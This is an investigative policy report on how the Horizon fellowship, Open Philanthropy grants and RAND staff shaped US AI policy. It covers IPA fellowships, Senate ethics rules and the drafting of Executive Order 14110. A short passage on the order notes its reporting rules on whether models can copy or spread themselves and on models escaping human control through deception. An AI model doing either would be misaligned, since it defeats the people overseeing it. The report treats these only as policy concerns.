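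Horizon pays its fellows, while the host office supervises and directs all their work, according to a call for applicants reposted by Opportunity Desk. For placements from 2026, the call listed $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 for health care. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists higher rates, including at least $190,000 for senior fellows. If an agency doesn't reimburse Horizon for the salary, Horizon's donors are paying for its full-time specialist.

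Horizon has placed fellows in the White House, the Defense Department and Commerce, according to the recruiting post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Open Philanthropy's grant paid the first group of fellows. If one of them worked in the White House and the government reimbursed none of that pay, a billionaire's money paid a White House staff member through Open Philanthropy and Horizon. Proving this for a named person would require Horizon's accounts and the person's agreement with the agency, which should record how the two sides split the cost.

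One would also need to check which law the fellow came in under, since the IPA is not the only option. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023), for instance, also covers Schedule A(r), a separate hiring authority for fellowships.

OPM says the IPA program, which brings some fellows into agencies, is not a way to help people change careers, and that agencies should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs. Binghamton's notice, however, advertises the fellowship as a way to launch a career in the federal government. That doesn't make any particular placement unlawful, but Congress could reasonably ask whether a law for lending established employees suits fellowships meant to create new officials.

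### Eric Schmidt and the science office

The best-documented case of a technology billionaire's money supporting White House staff involves Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, not the AI safety network. In March 2022 Politico reported that his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid people at OSTP, the White House science office. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, summarized that article and a later one in a letter to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar (Grassley (2023)).

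Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company, so it reportedly could not fund IPA posts itself. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, which paid the fellows through the Day One Project. More than 20 donors supported the project. By December 2022, Politico had counted more than two dozen Biden officials, across several agencies, whose salaries Schmidt had helped to fund this way.

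One fellow was Marc Aidinoff, a former Biden adviser. In an August 2021 email, an OSTP official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. Aidinoff held the fellowship for six weeks, until he became OSTP's acting chief of staff. In *Playing Both Sides*, a 2022 analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Ben Winters noted that OSTP's lawyers had urged another staff member to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship.

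Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence. It said that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors, that a neutral party distributed the money, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over appointments or policy. It added that OSTP had relied on pooled donations for more than 25 years. The statement did not mention the Aidinoff email. That email ties a particular donor to a particular official, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an anonymous pool, but it doesn't show that Schmidt Futures chose Aidinoff or asked him for anything.

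Grassley was concerned about Schmidt's investments, which reportedly included Google, the military AI contractor Rebellion Defense and two other AI companies, Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ. A donor with those holdings could profit from federal AI policy even if his gifts came with no conditions. Grassley asked OSTP to provide within two weeks a list of everyone who had worked there under the IPA during Biden's term, their IPA agreements and any records mentioning Schmidt.

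### Cruz's four letters

Ted Cruz turned the issue into an inquiry about AI. He wrote to Raimondo in July 2024, and also sent letters to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department. He cited White House figures showing that Biden's order had directed agencies to take more than 100 actions, and that by April they had met every deadline so far with only 150 new AI hires. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest of the work.

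Cruz's letter to the Commerce Department named four ways an agency could have coped: hire more people, pause other projects, give existing staff extra duties or bring in fellows under the IPA (Senate Commerce Committee). The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, replaced the first three with an ellipsis, so that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows." Axios' *Scoop* printed the shortened version. The full sentence offers borrowed staff as one possible explanation, and Cruz gave no figures to show that it was the right one.

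Cruz's evidence of outside payments came from the press. He cited Politico's reporting on Schmidt and a March 2024 New York Post article alleging that Moskovitz was paying fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce. Of those three, Cruz wrote only to Commerce. He also did not write to OSTP, where Schmidt's money had gone.

Neither example supports Cruz's charge that large AI companies were steering policy from inside the government, or the press release's reference to "Big Tech companies' funding" of salaries. Schmidt had left Google's top job, and his money went through a nonprofit. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, but the fellowship money came from his philanthropy. Cruz did not identify any AI company that had paid a federal official, and an ordinary company could not have lent an employee to an agency under the IPA.

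The label does point to a real problem, because both men also had money in AI companies. The Examiner reported that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Cruz could have argued that rich investors in AI were helping to pay officials who worked on AI. That would still have been a serious claim, and easier to defend than one about companies.

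Cruz was right about the missing records, citing GAO for the fact that agencies did not have to report IPA assignments to OPM. But he exaggerated in describing the program as a source of talent "at no cost," because the agencies in GAO's review often reimbursed the employer. The press release's charge of "zero transparency" was also too strong, since Buchanan's papers were later released, though only after a records request.

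The letter to NSF (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) made the same accusations and added that NSF had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions without saying which organizations the people came from or what they would work on. NSF has long borrowed scientists from universities, so the large number of positions is weak evidence about AI policy.

Cruz asked both agencies for details of their staff and copies of the IPA agreements. The agreements would have been the most useful, because they should show how much each agency repaid. They would not necessarily name the lending organization's donors, and Cruz did not ask who the donors were. It is unclear whether any of the four agencies answered him. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked it for comment in 2026.

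### Did both presidents use the Act to hire AI experts?

Buchanan told the Examiner that Biden and Trump had both used the IPA to hire AI experts. Both administrations certainly used it to bring in people from outside the government. During Trump's first term, the agencies in GAO's review began 301 such assignments in the three fiscal years from October 2017 to September 2020.

The evidence on AI is a little weaker. In one of GAO's cases, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, borrowed a program manager from a federally funded research center to develop AI programs. GAO did not date the assignment, and its review period began in October 2015. The manager might have started under President Barack Obama, but more likely started under Trump, who was president for most of that period.

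Buchanan also said that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government. The Act explicitly covers universities, but GAO's 1989 review described its original purpose as better cooperation between federal, state and local governments, and found that agencies no longer emphasized that purpose. Buchanan's assignment was a normal use of the program as it had developed.

The comparison with Trump rebuts the suggestion that Biden's staff had found an obscure loophole. It is less useful for judging influence, because a DARPA program manager runs research projects, while Buchanan helped shape export controls from the White House.

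## Who pays for technology fellows in Congress, and which party's offices take them?

Outside organizations pay the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, so congressional offices get full-time specialists for free. Critics of Open Philanthropy bring up the Horizon Institute for Public Service more often than any other fellowship program. By 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

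### How Horizon began and who funds it

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, was on CSET's founding team, where he studied the AI workforce and helped recruit staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said people who knew the technology well often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and there were few programs he could send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit yet, so the program opened for applications in 2021 under Open Philanthropy's name.

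In January 2022, Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to a first class of 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress, according to its grant record.

Horizon became a separate organization that year but did not pay those fellows in 2022. Its tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows two employees, no grants and total spending of $222,005, far too little for 15 salaries. The money came from Open Philanthropy, which had told applicants it would pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organization. Critics are therefore right that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's philanthropy paid people in the first class who worked in Congress.

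The two employees were Zwetsloot and Joan Gass, the managing director. The third board member was Helen Toner, another member of CSET's founding team. The 2024 filing no longer listed Toner among the officers and directors. The Washington Examiner reported that Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
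| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $20.0 million |

All of Horizon's 2022 revenue appears to have come from Moskovitz and Tuna's network. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile built from donors' tax filings, lists $11,837,990 from the pair's foundation, Good Ventures, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but the two grants add up exactly to Horizon's 2022 revenue.

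The later money is harder to trace. Grantable lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. All three manage donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend gifts and can stay anonymous. These gifts make up more than half of the $30.1 million on Grantable's list (which is slightly too high, since Horizon reported $29.4 million in revenue for the three years). Moskovitz and Tuna may have supplied some or none of this money. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

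Horizon's other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which gave $75,000. Horizon says it takes no money from governments or companies, according to a profile by the fundraising site fundsforNGOs. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon also turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Under that rule, Horizon would turn down someone who wanted help with a bill but could still accept a donor who expected policy to improve, in the donor's view, once more people who study AI and biological risks were working in Washington.

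### One fellow's route to the Senate

Max Katz, one of the first two fellows in Congress, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, to work on technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus, according to Open Philanthropy's biographies of the fellows. He has a doctorate in physics and came from Nvidia, where he helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers for research.

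The program's call for applications, published by Open Philanthropy, set a deadline of September 15, 2021 for a résumé, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation of up to 200 words. The organizers picked the class in November and December, with help from outside advisers. Zwetsloot has said that he ran the project independently. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the funder had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But renewing a fellowship required Open Philanthropy's agreement.

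Congressional fellows trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, in January or June, and then had three weeks to find an office. They were paid throughout. The program introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but offices chose whom to take, and fellows could decline offers. Fellows who didn't find an office had to leave the program.

Once Katz started, Open Philanthropy's grant paid for him, and Heinrich's office directed his work. A spokesperson for Heinrich told Politico in 2023 that the office's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff, and that the senator decided policy himself.

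The funder's best chance to influence the outcome was therefore in deciding who entered the candidate pool, because offices never met the people the program turned away. Offices could still reject every candidate they met, hire from elsewhere, or ignore a fellow's advice.

The current program works much the same way, except that Horizon now runs it and pays the fellows. Training takes about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, and covers how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. Horizon then funds fellows for one or two years, and they can spend the first at a think tank and the second in Congress. Most receive more than one offer, according to Opportunity Desk. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000, or $70,000 for junior fellows, most of them recent graduates. Zwetsloot said he kept pay low enough to avoid attracting people who would later refuse an ordinary government salary.

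He wants them to stay, and over 90 percent of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's 2026 notice. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its AI fellow full-time. A former fellow on a congressional payroll no longer depends on Horizon for a salary, although the program can still take credit for getting that person into Congress.

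### Did the program screen for beliefs?

Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they do not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico compared these statements with a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said the selectors would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation." That language was gone from Horizon's page about the fellowship by October 2023.

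The original call for applications was looser, requiring an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, or relevant experience or expertise. A machine learning researcher who dismissed talk of extinction could have met this requirement on expertise alone.

The 2022 wording and the denial can both be true, because people can be interested in a subject without holding a particular opinion about it. But "global catastrophic risks" is not a neutral term. People who regard the idea as science fiction are unlikely to say they share a funder's interest in it, and the statement of motivation gave the selectors a fair idea of what each applicant cared about. A program could end up with a like-minded class without rejecting anyone for disagreeing.

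Three of the 15 biographies of the first class mention earlier work at organizations concerned with extreme or very long-term risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Michael Yang, by contrast, had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, to work on equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. Katarina Watney joined an office of the Department of Health and Human Services that coordinated responses to health emergencies. These careers suggest that the program did not admit only people who feared a machine takeover, though a biography can't show what someone believes about AI.

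Where Horizon advertises also affects who applies. An effective altruism opportunities board listed the 2026 fellowship under "global catastrophic risks", and a recruiting post appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI. University job boards also advertised the fellowship. An anonymous, sympathetic source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about both effective altruism and export controls. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and overly burdensome AI regulation.

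The best evidence would be the applications, with names removed. If skeptics got in as often as worried applicants with equally good qualifications, Horizon's denial would be hard to dispute.

### The law and the ethics rules

Politico and the Washington Examiner wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress. The Act's text does not support this for members' offices or committees. Its definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not obviously an agency.

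Fellows in Congress don't need the Act's exception to the criminal ban on outside pay for government work, because that ban applies to the executive branch. The House and Senate have their own rules for people paid by someone else.

An executive agency can repay the organization that lends it an employee, as the government did with Georgetown for Ben Buchanan. But ethics rules prohibit a congressional office from contributing to a fellow's stipend, according to *How to host a fellow*, a guide from TechCongress, another nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. A congressional fellow therefore depends more on private money than Buchanan did.

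The Senate requires more disclosure than the House. Supervisors must report anyone who works for a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, under a rule printed in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). They file when the fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves, according to the committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021). The report gives the source and amount of the pay. A fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

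The Senate also bars fellows from handling issues related to the interests of "the individual company or industry" that funds them, and offices must avoid even the appearance of a conflict, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has campaigned for tighter rules on fellowships. The House's restriction is broader on paper. Its ethics manual forbids duties that would bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization", apart from adding to the fellow's knowledge. But POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reports that the House did not require anyone to disclose who was paying, so outsiders had little chance of spotting a breach.

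Even the Senate's records have gaps. POGO examined 442 reports that Senate offices filed between April 2016 and July 2018. About 14 percent did not name the source of the fellow's pay, and about 14 percent left out the amount.

These rules work better for fellows paid by companies than for those paid by philanthropies. If an oil company paid a fellow to work on drilling law, the conflict of interest would be obvious. Horizon is a nonprofit that reported no lobbying in 2022, and it is hard to say how it would benefit directly from a law on AI. Its donors may care a great deal about that law, but fellows use the Senate form to report who pays them, and that is Horizon. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that Congress should have full disclosure of where such fellows come from. Requiring sponsors to name their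 largest donors would provide much of that disclosure.

A fellow's finances may stay private too. In 2021, only fellows who earned at least $132,552 had to file a financial disclosure report with the Senate. Horizon's base salary in 2023 was well below that, so the public usually could not check whether a fellow who came from an AI company still owned its shares.

### Republican and Democratic offices

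The Examiner counted nine Republican placements and six Democratic ones but did not list the offices or explain how it classified committees. Press reports identify five senators who have taken Horizon fellows. One of those fellows was Katz, from the first class.

| Senator | Party | The fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Heinrich, New Mexico | Democrat | Katz in 2022; an AI fellow in the office in 2023 |
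| Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut | Democrat | An AI fellow who came directly from OpenAI |
| Mike Rounds, South Dakota | Republican | An AI fellow in 2023 |
| Todd Young, Indiana | Republican | A biosecurity fellow with limited involvement in AI policy |
| Jim Banks, Indiana | Republican | A fellow whose role the office would not discuss |

Of the four senators who had fellows in 2023, two were Democrats and two were Republicans. Three of them, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, were the senators helping the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Photographs show the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Banks, who had a fellow later, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill on chip exports. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill.

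Committee placements are harder to assign to a party, because each party has its own committee staff and the published accounts don't show which staff Horizon fellows joined. Fellows have worked for the House committees on science and on foreign affairs and for the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. None of the first class went to the House, so these placements presumably date from 2023 or later, when Republicans controlled the chamber.

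The same is true of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Democratic chair when its fellow was there, while Ted Cruz led its Republicans. Cruz began his inquiry into outside funding of AI fellows the following year. A committee aide told Politico in 2023 that the committee had long benefited from fellowship programs.

There were only 15 placements, so reclassifying two would turn the Republican lead into a Democratic one. The split also depends on which offices had vacancies and which party controlled Congress, since the majority has more staff and more bills to write. Still, Horizon placed fellows with both parties, and its think tank placements have included the conservative Heritage Foundation.

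Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. If the Examiner's count of 15 was complete, fewer than one in five had gone to Congress. A full account of the program's partisan balance would also have to include the fellows placed in agencies, whose political leaders changed in January 2025, and in think tanks.

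An office's party also doesn't show which party the fellow supports. TechCongress tells its fellows to find out whether an office's politics suit them before accepting a place, which suggests that some mismatch is common enough to need a warning.

### Other fellowships

When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), whose fellowships bring scientists into Congress and federal agencies. The comparison is partly fair, because TechCongress also pays its fellows in full and leaves the choice to the offices, which interview candidates as they would any others. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in Congress in 2026, its sixteenth class, as many as the Examiner counted for Horizon over several years.

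An office that has just had a TechCongress fellow generally can't take another the next year, because fellows are not supposed to replace regular employees. This makes it harder for an office to rely on TechCongress for technology advice year after year. Horizon mentions no such safeguard in its published descriptions.

The programs are more connected than the comparison implies. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to tax data in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Open Philanthropy's first congressional fellows also trained with an unnamed partner organization, whose winter schedule closely resembled TechCongress's. If the partner was TechCongress, Katz came to the Senate through both programs.

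Private groups were sponsoring congressional fellows long before the argument about AI began. The engineers' society IEEE-USA chooses its own fellows and gives each a $95,000 stipend and $5,000 for moving, according to its *General Information*. The American Political Science Association's 2025–26 class included health professionals sponsored by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and federal employees sponsored by their own agencies, according to APSA's *Fellowship FAQs*.

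Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight favors a stricter standard. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. Applied evenly, this rule could also keep a health foundation's fellows away from much of health policy, even though the foundation presumably sponsors them to work on health. The rule is clear, but Congress would lose many of the fellows it finds most useful unless funders with no policy interests in their subjects paid for them.

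Corporate funding raises a more direct concern, because a company that sells AI products has a commercial interest in the rules. In 2023 technology companies were reportedly helping to fund AI fellows placed through AAAS. The Senate seems to have written its restriction on company and industry funding for such cases. Horizon says it refuses corporate money, which avoids this problem, although its early funding came from a couple with investments in the industry.

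### The shortage of technical staff

The main argument for all these programs is that Congress has too few people who understand the technology. Demand for fellows exceeds supply. According to figures in Open Philanthropy's call, about 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019, and in 2020 TechCongress received seven offers for every fellow it had selected. Some of that demand must come from the fact that fellows are free to the offices. But an office still has to provide a desk and a supervisor, and it would be unlikely to do that for someone who wasn't useful.

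*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation of the program by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, says that less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government and attributes this to low pay and slow hiring. It also quotes Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge was making a case for donations and relied partly on interviews with Horizon's fellows, but its diagnosis is widely shared. Critics of Open Philanthropy's network also told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington lacked people with technical expertise.

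Zwetsloot has argued that offices without their own experts are vulnerable to corporate lobbyists. A company can send a specialist to explain why a proposed rule won't work, and an aide who covers six other subjects may have no answer. A fellow who knows how models are trained can at least tell when the specialist is exaggerating. But the office then depends on the fellow's private sponsor to choose its expert. If most of the available AI fellows are worried about the same risks, the office may hear one view from several people and mistake it for a consensus. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained to Politico that the network was much better organized and funded than the groups concerned with bias, privacy and other present harms.

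More fellowships with different sponsors would help with that, and so would public money. Congress had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The office's board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each chamber, so neither party controlled its agenda. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could restart the office by funding it again. The personnel Act lists the office as an agency, so a revived office could borrow university scientists and repay their employers.

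Reviving it would let Congress choose more of its own experts. But it was a research office whose studies could take a year or more, so a senator who needed the wording of an AI bill checked within days would still have to hire an expert or take a fellow. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that the government needs permanent experts. Congress could start by giving members and committees money to hire them, at salaries that Horizon fellows would accept when their fellowships ended.

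## How far did people in the network shape Biden's AI policy?

People in the network had their clearest influence on the security provisions of Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff reportedly helped to draft. Members of the network who worked in the White House helped design the chip export controls, but those controls also had strong backers with no connection to AI safety. The network's most ambitious proposal, to require a license for building advanced AI, never became law.

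Jason Matheny had said years earlier that he wanted effective altruists to have this kind of influence. In 2017, while working at IARPA, he told an effective altruism forum that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions." He said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that contractors and think tanks could influence the government from outside, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. The speech is good evidence of what Matheny hoped for, but he gave it six years before the order, and it doesn't show whether the plan worked.

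### RAND and the executive order

In October 2023 Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action," a remark the Washington Examiner quoted. He said he expected the White House to issue the executive action the following week. Biden signed the AI executive order on October 30.

That December, Politico reported that RAND had given the White House written drafts as well as analysis. Ted Cruz summarized the article in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary, RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues provided "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, on safety and security. The scientist, Jeff Alstott, had worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND.

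RAND described a smaller role for itself. A spokesperson said at the time that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. In 2025, a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had given technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Initial recommendations can include pages of proposed text, and Matheny could truthfully credit RAND's work without having written any of it himself. So there is fairly strong evidence that RAND staff sent the White House ideas, and they probably sent wording too. But without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much of that wording survived editing by White House staff and the departments.

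Alstott's old job may have helped, since he knew how the NSC staff worked and probably knew some of the people handling the order. Still, officials didn't need a personal connection to think of RAND, which runs four federally funded research centers.

### Did the order adopt all six of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" a senior RAND official had given Congress. He meant Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that existing AI models could already help nonstate groups carry out biological attacks, and that without safeguards a lone attacker would eventually be able to cause a pandemic. He then listed six actions the government could take.

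The table compares them with the order's text, from the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is training powerful models on them | Made owners report the clusters. Told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud services | Partly |
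| Make developers protect frontier models against theft and leaks | Made developers tell the government what protections they used | Disclosure only |
| Have independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, with the option of holding unsafe ones back | Made developers report the results of safety tests, including their own | Mostly not |
| Create a safe harbor in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing in Section 4 | No |
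| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, verify their customers | Told the White House science office to write a framework encouraging customer screening. Told agencies to make its use a condition of research funding | Partly |
| Make sellers screen DNA above a certain length for dangerous sequences | Covered sequence screening in the same framework, with no set length | Partly |

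Cruz was mostly right about the subjects, since Section 4 of the order deals with five of the six. But he was wrong to suggest that Biden adopted the recommendations as Alstott made them. Alstott wanted the government to require several things that the order only encouraged or asked companies to disclose.

The order differed most clearly from Alstott's third recommendation, which was that the government require independent reviews like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. A model that failed its review could be held back until its developer had fixed the problems. Under the order, a company whose model did badly in tests had to report the results but could still release it. Biden did ask the Homeland Security secretary for recommendations on regulating models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

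Only the order's health provisions contain something like the fourth recommendation, a program for collecting reports of clinical errors caused by AI. That program wouldn't help a frontier lab warn its competitors about a dangerous model.

Some smaller details look more like the network's work. Alstott suggested applying his security rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the order used the same number for its reporting rule. The order also made developers report any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself, and its definition of a risky model covered models that could escape human control through deception. AI safety researchers had worried about both possibilities for years, while most other people in AI policy had paid little attention to either.

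These details fit Politico's account of RAND's drafting, but they don't show who influenced whom. By mid-September the White House was probably well into writing the order. If Alstott was already exchanging text with officials, his testimony could just as easily have drawn on their draft. Someone else could also have suggested 10^26 to both, since it is a round number above the training compute of any model at the time.

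One of the overlapping provisions, the rules on foreign cloud customers, built on Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. That order was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services anonymously. Biden's order extended the idea to foreigners who rent computing power to train large AI models.

In his letter to RAND, Cruz also argued that Section 4 was a plan to control speech, citing RAND's separate contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for disinformation research. Section 4 required Commerce to study ways to label AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and to prevent AI from producing sexual images of children. But it didn't tell companies what opinions their models could express, and none of Alstott's six recommendations concerned speech.

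Cruz also asked RAND to explain its role in the drafting and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He gave Matheny two weeks to respond. A full answer would be much better evidence than a comparison of texts.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND

Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $26 million in 2023, compared with the $15.5 million that press reports mentioned that autumn. In April it gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Politico reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave a further $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny divided that money among the training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China and the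 research fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).

The three gifts add up to $26 million. The year's total may have been $30 million, because an undated Open Philanthropy record lists a $14 million biosecurity gift that may be the one Politico reported as $10 million. Later gifts included $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott directed.

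Cruz's figure of $16 million for AI work in 2023 was correct. It is the total of the April and October gifts, excluding biosecurity. He was wrong to describe Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but the company didn't own or run his philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money, so it didn't commission particular findings. But it knew his record, and wrote that it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. The most likely effect of the money was to let RAND employ more people on AI risk, so it had specialists available when the White House wanted help. None of the grant descriptions mentions the order, and the October gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting.

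The grants also caused unease inside RAND. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a December 2023 press report, mentioned internal scrutiny of the grants but didn't say how many employees were concerned. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported accusations within RAND that it was pushing an effective altruist agenda. These reports establish that some employees worried about RAND's independence, but they don't identify a study that RAND changed to please a funder.

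### The House letter to NIST

RAND may also have stood to receive federal money under the order. On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed it, NIST staff told House Science Committee aides that the agency planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. The aides saw no sign of a competition or a public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on its new AI Safety Institute on November 17 or when it briefed congressional staff on December 11.

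Six members of the committee wrote to NIST on December 14. They included the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They criticized the lack of a competition and said that outside AI safety groups often "fail to provide evidence of their claims." In a footnote, they listed a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of research that hadn't gone through academic peer review. Alstott had given the Senate his strongest warnings on the same subject three months earlier.

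The letter didn't name the two groups. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, said one of the groups was RAND. The policy specialist worked for a company with its own interest in how NIST would test AI, so their word alone isn't conclusive. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and hadn't decided anything.

If NIST did plan to choose RAND without a competition, the committee was right to object. An organization that helps draft an order should have to compete for any money awarded under it. The lawmakers' complaint about evidence was also reasonable, although it applied to much of the field in 2023. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, saw the letter as a sign that Congress was starting to see how much measurement mattered in regulating AI.

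### The parts of the order with other origins

Section 4 takes up less than a quarter of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and its long passages on critical infrastructure, government cybersecurity and AI-generated images have little to do with Alstott's list.

The rest of the order dealt largely with problems that civil rights groups, unions and consumer advocates had been raising. Biden told the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. He asked for guidance on landlords' use of automated tenant screening and on discrimination in housing advertisements. He also asked for guidance to help federal contractors avoid discrimination when they used AI in hiring.

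Biden asked his economic advisers to study AI's effects on jobs and told the Labor Department to look at how the government could help displaced workers. The department also had to remind employers that they must pay people for all the hours they work, even if software monitors them. Other sections covered visas for AI researchers, competition in the chip industry, patient safety and privacy.

These provisions had separate authors and sources. The order's minimum safeguards for government uses of AI drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and on NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Several civil rights provisions built on an earlier Biden order about racial equity. Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on the domestic provisions, had a background in Democratic economic policy. Pirate Wires criticized the administration as being "of two minds" about the industry and doubted that everyone writing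 the administration's AI policy agreed on putting American leadership first.

Biden would almost certainly have signed an AI order without RAND's help, and that order might well have had the same sections on workers, civil rights and government use. It's less clear whether it would have required developers to report on their largest models or mentioned models evading human control.

### What Trump's 2026 order suggests

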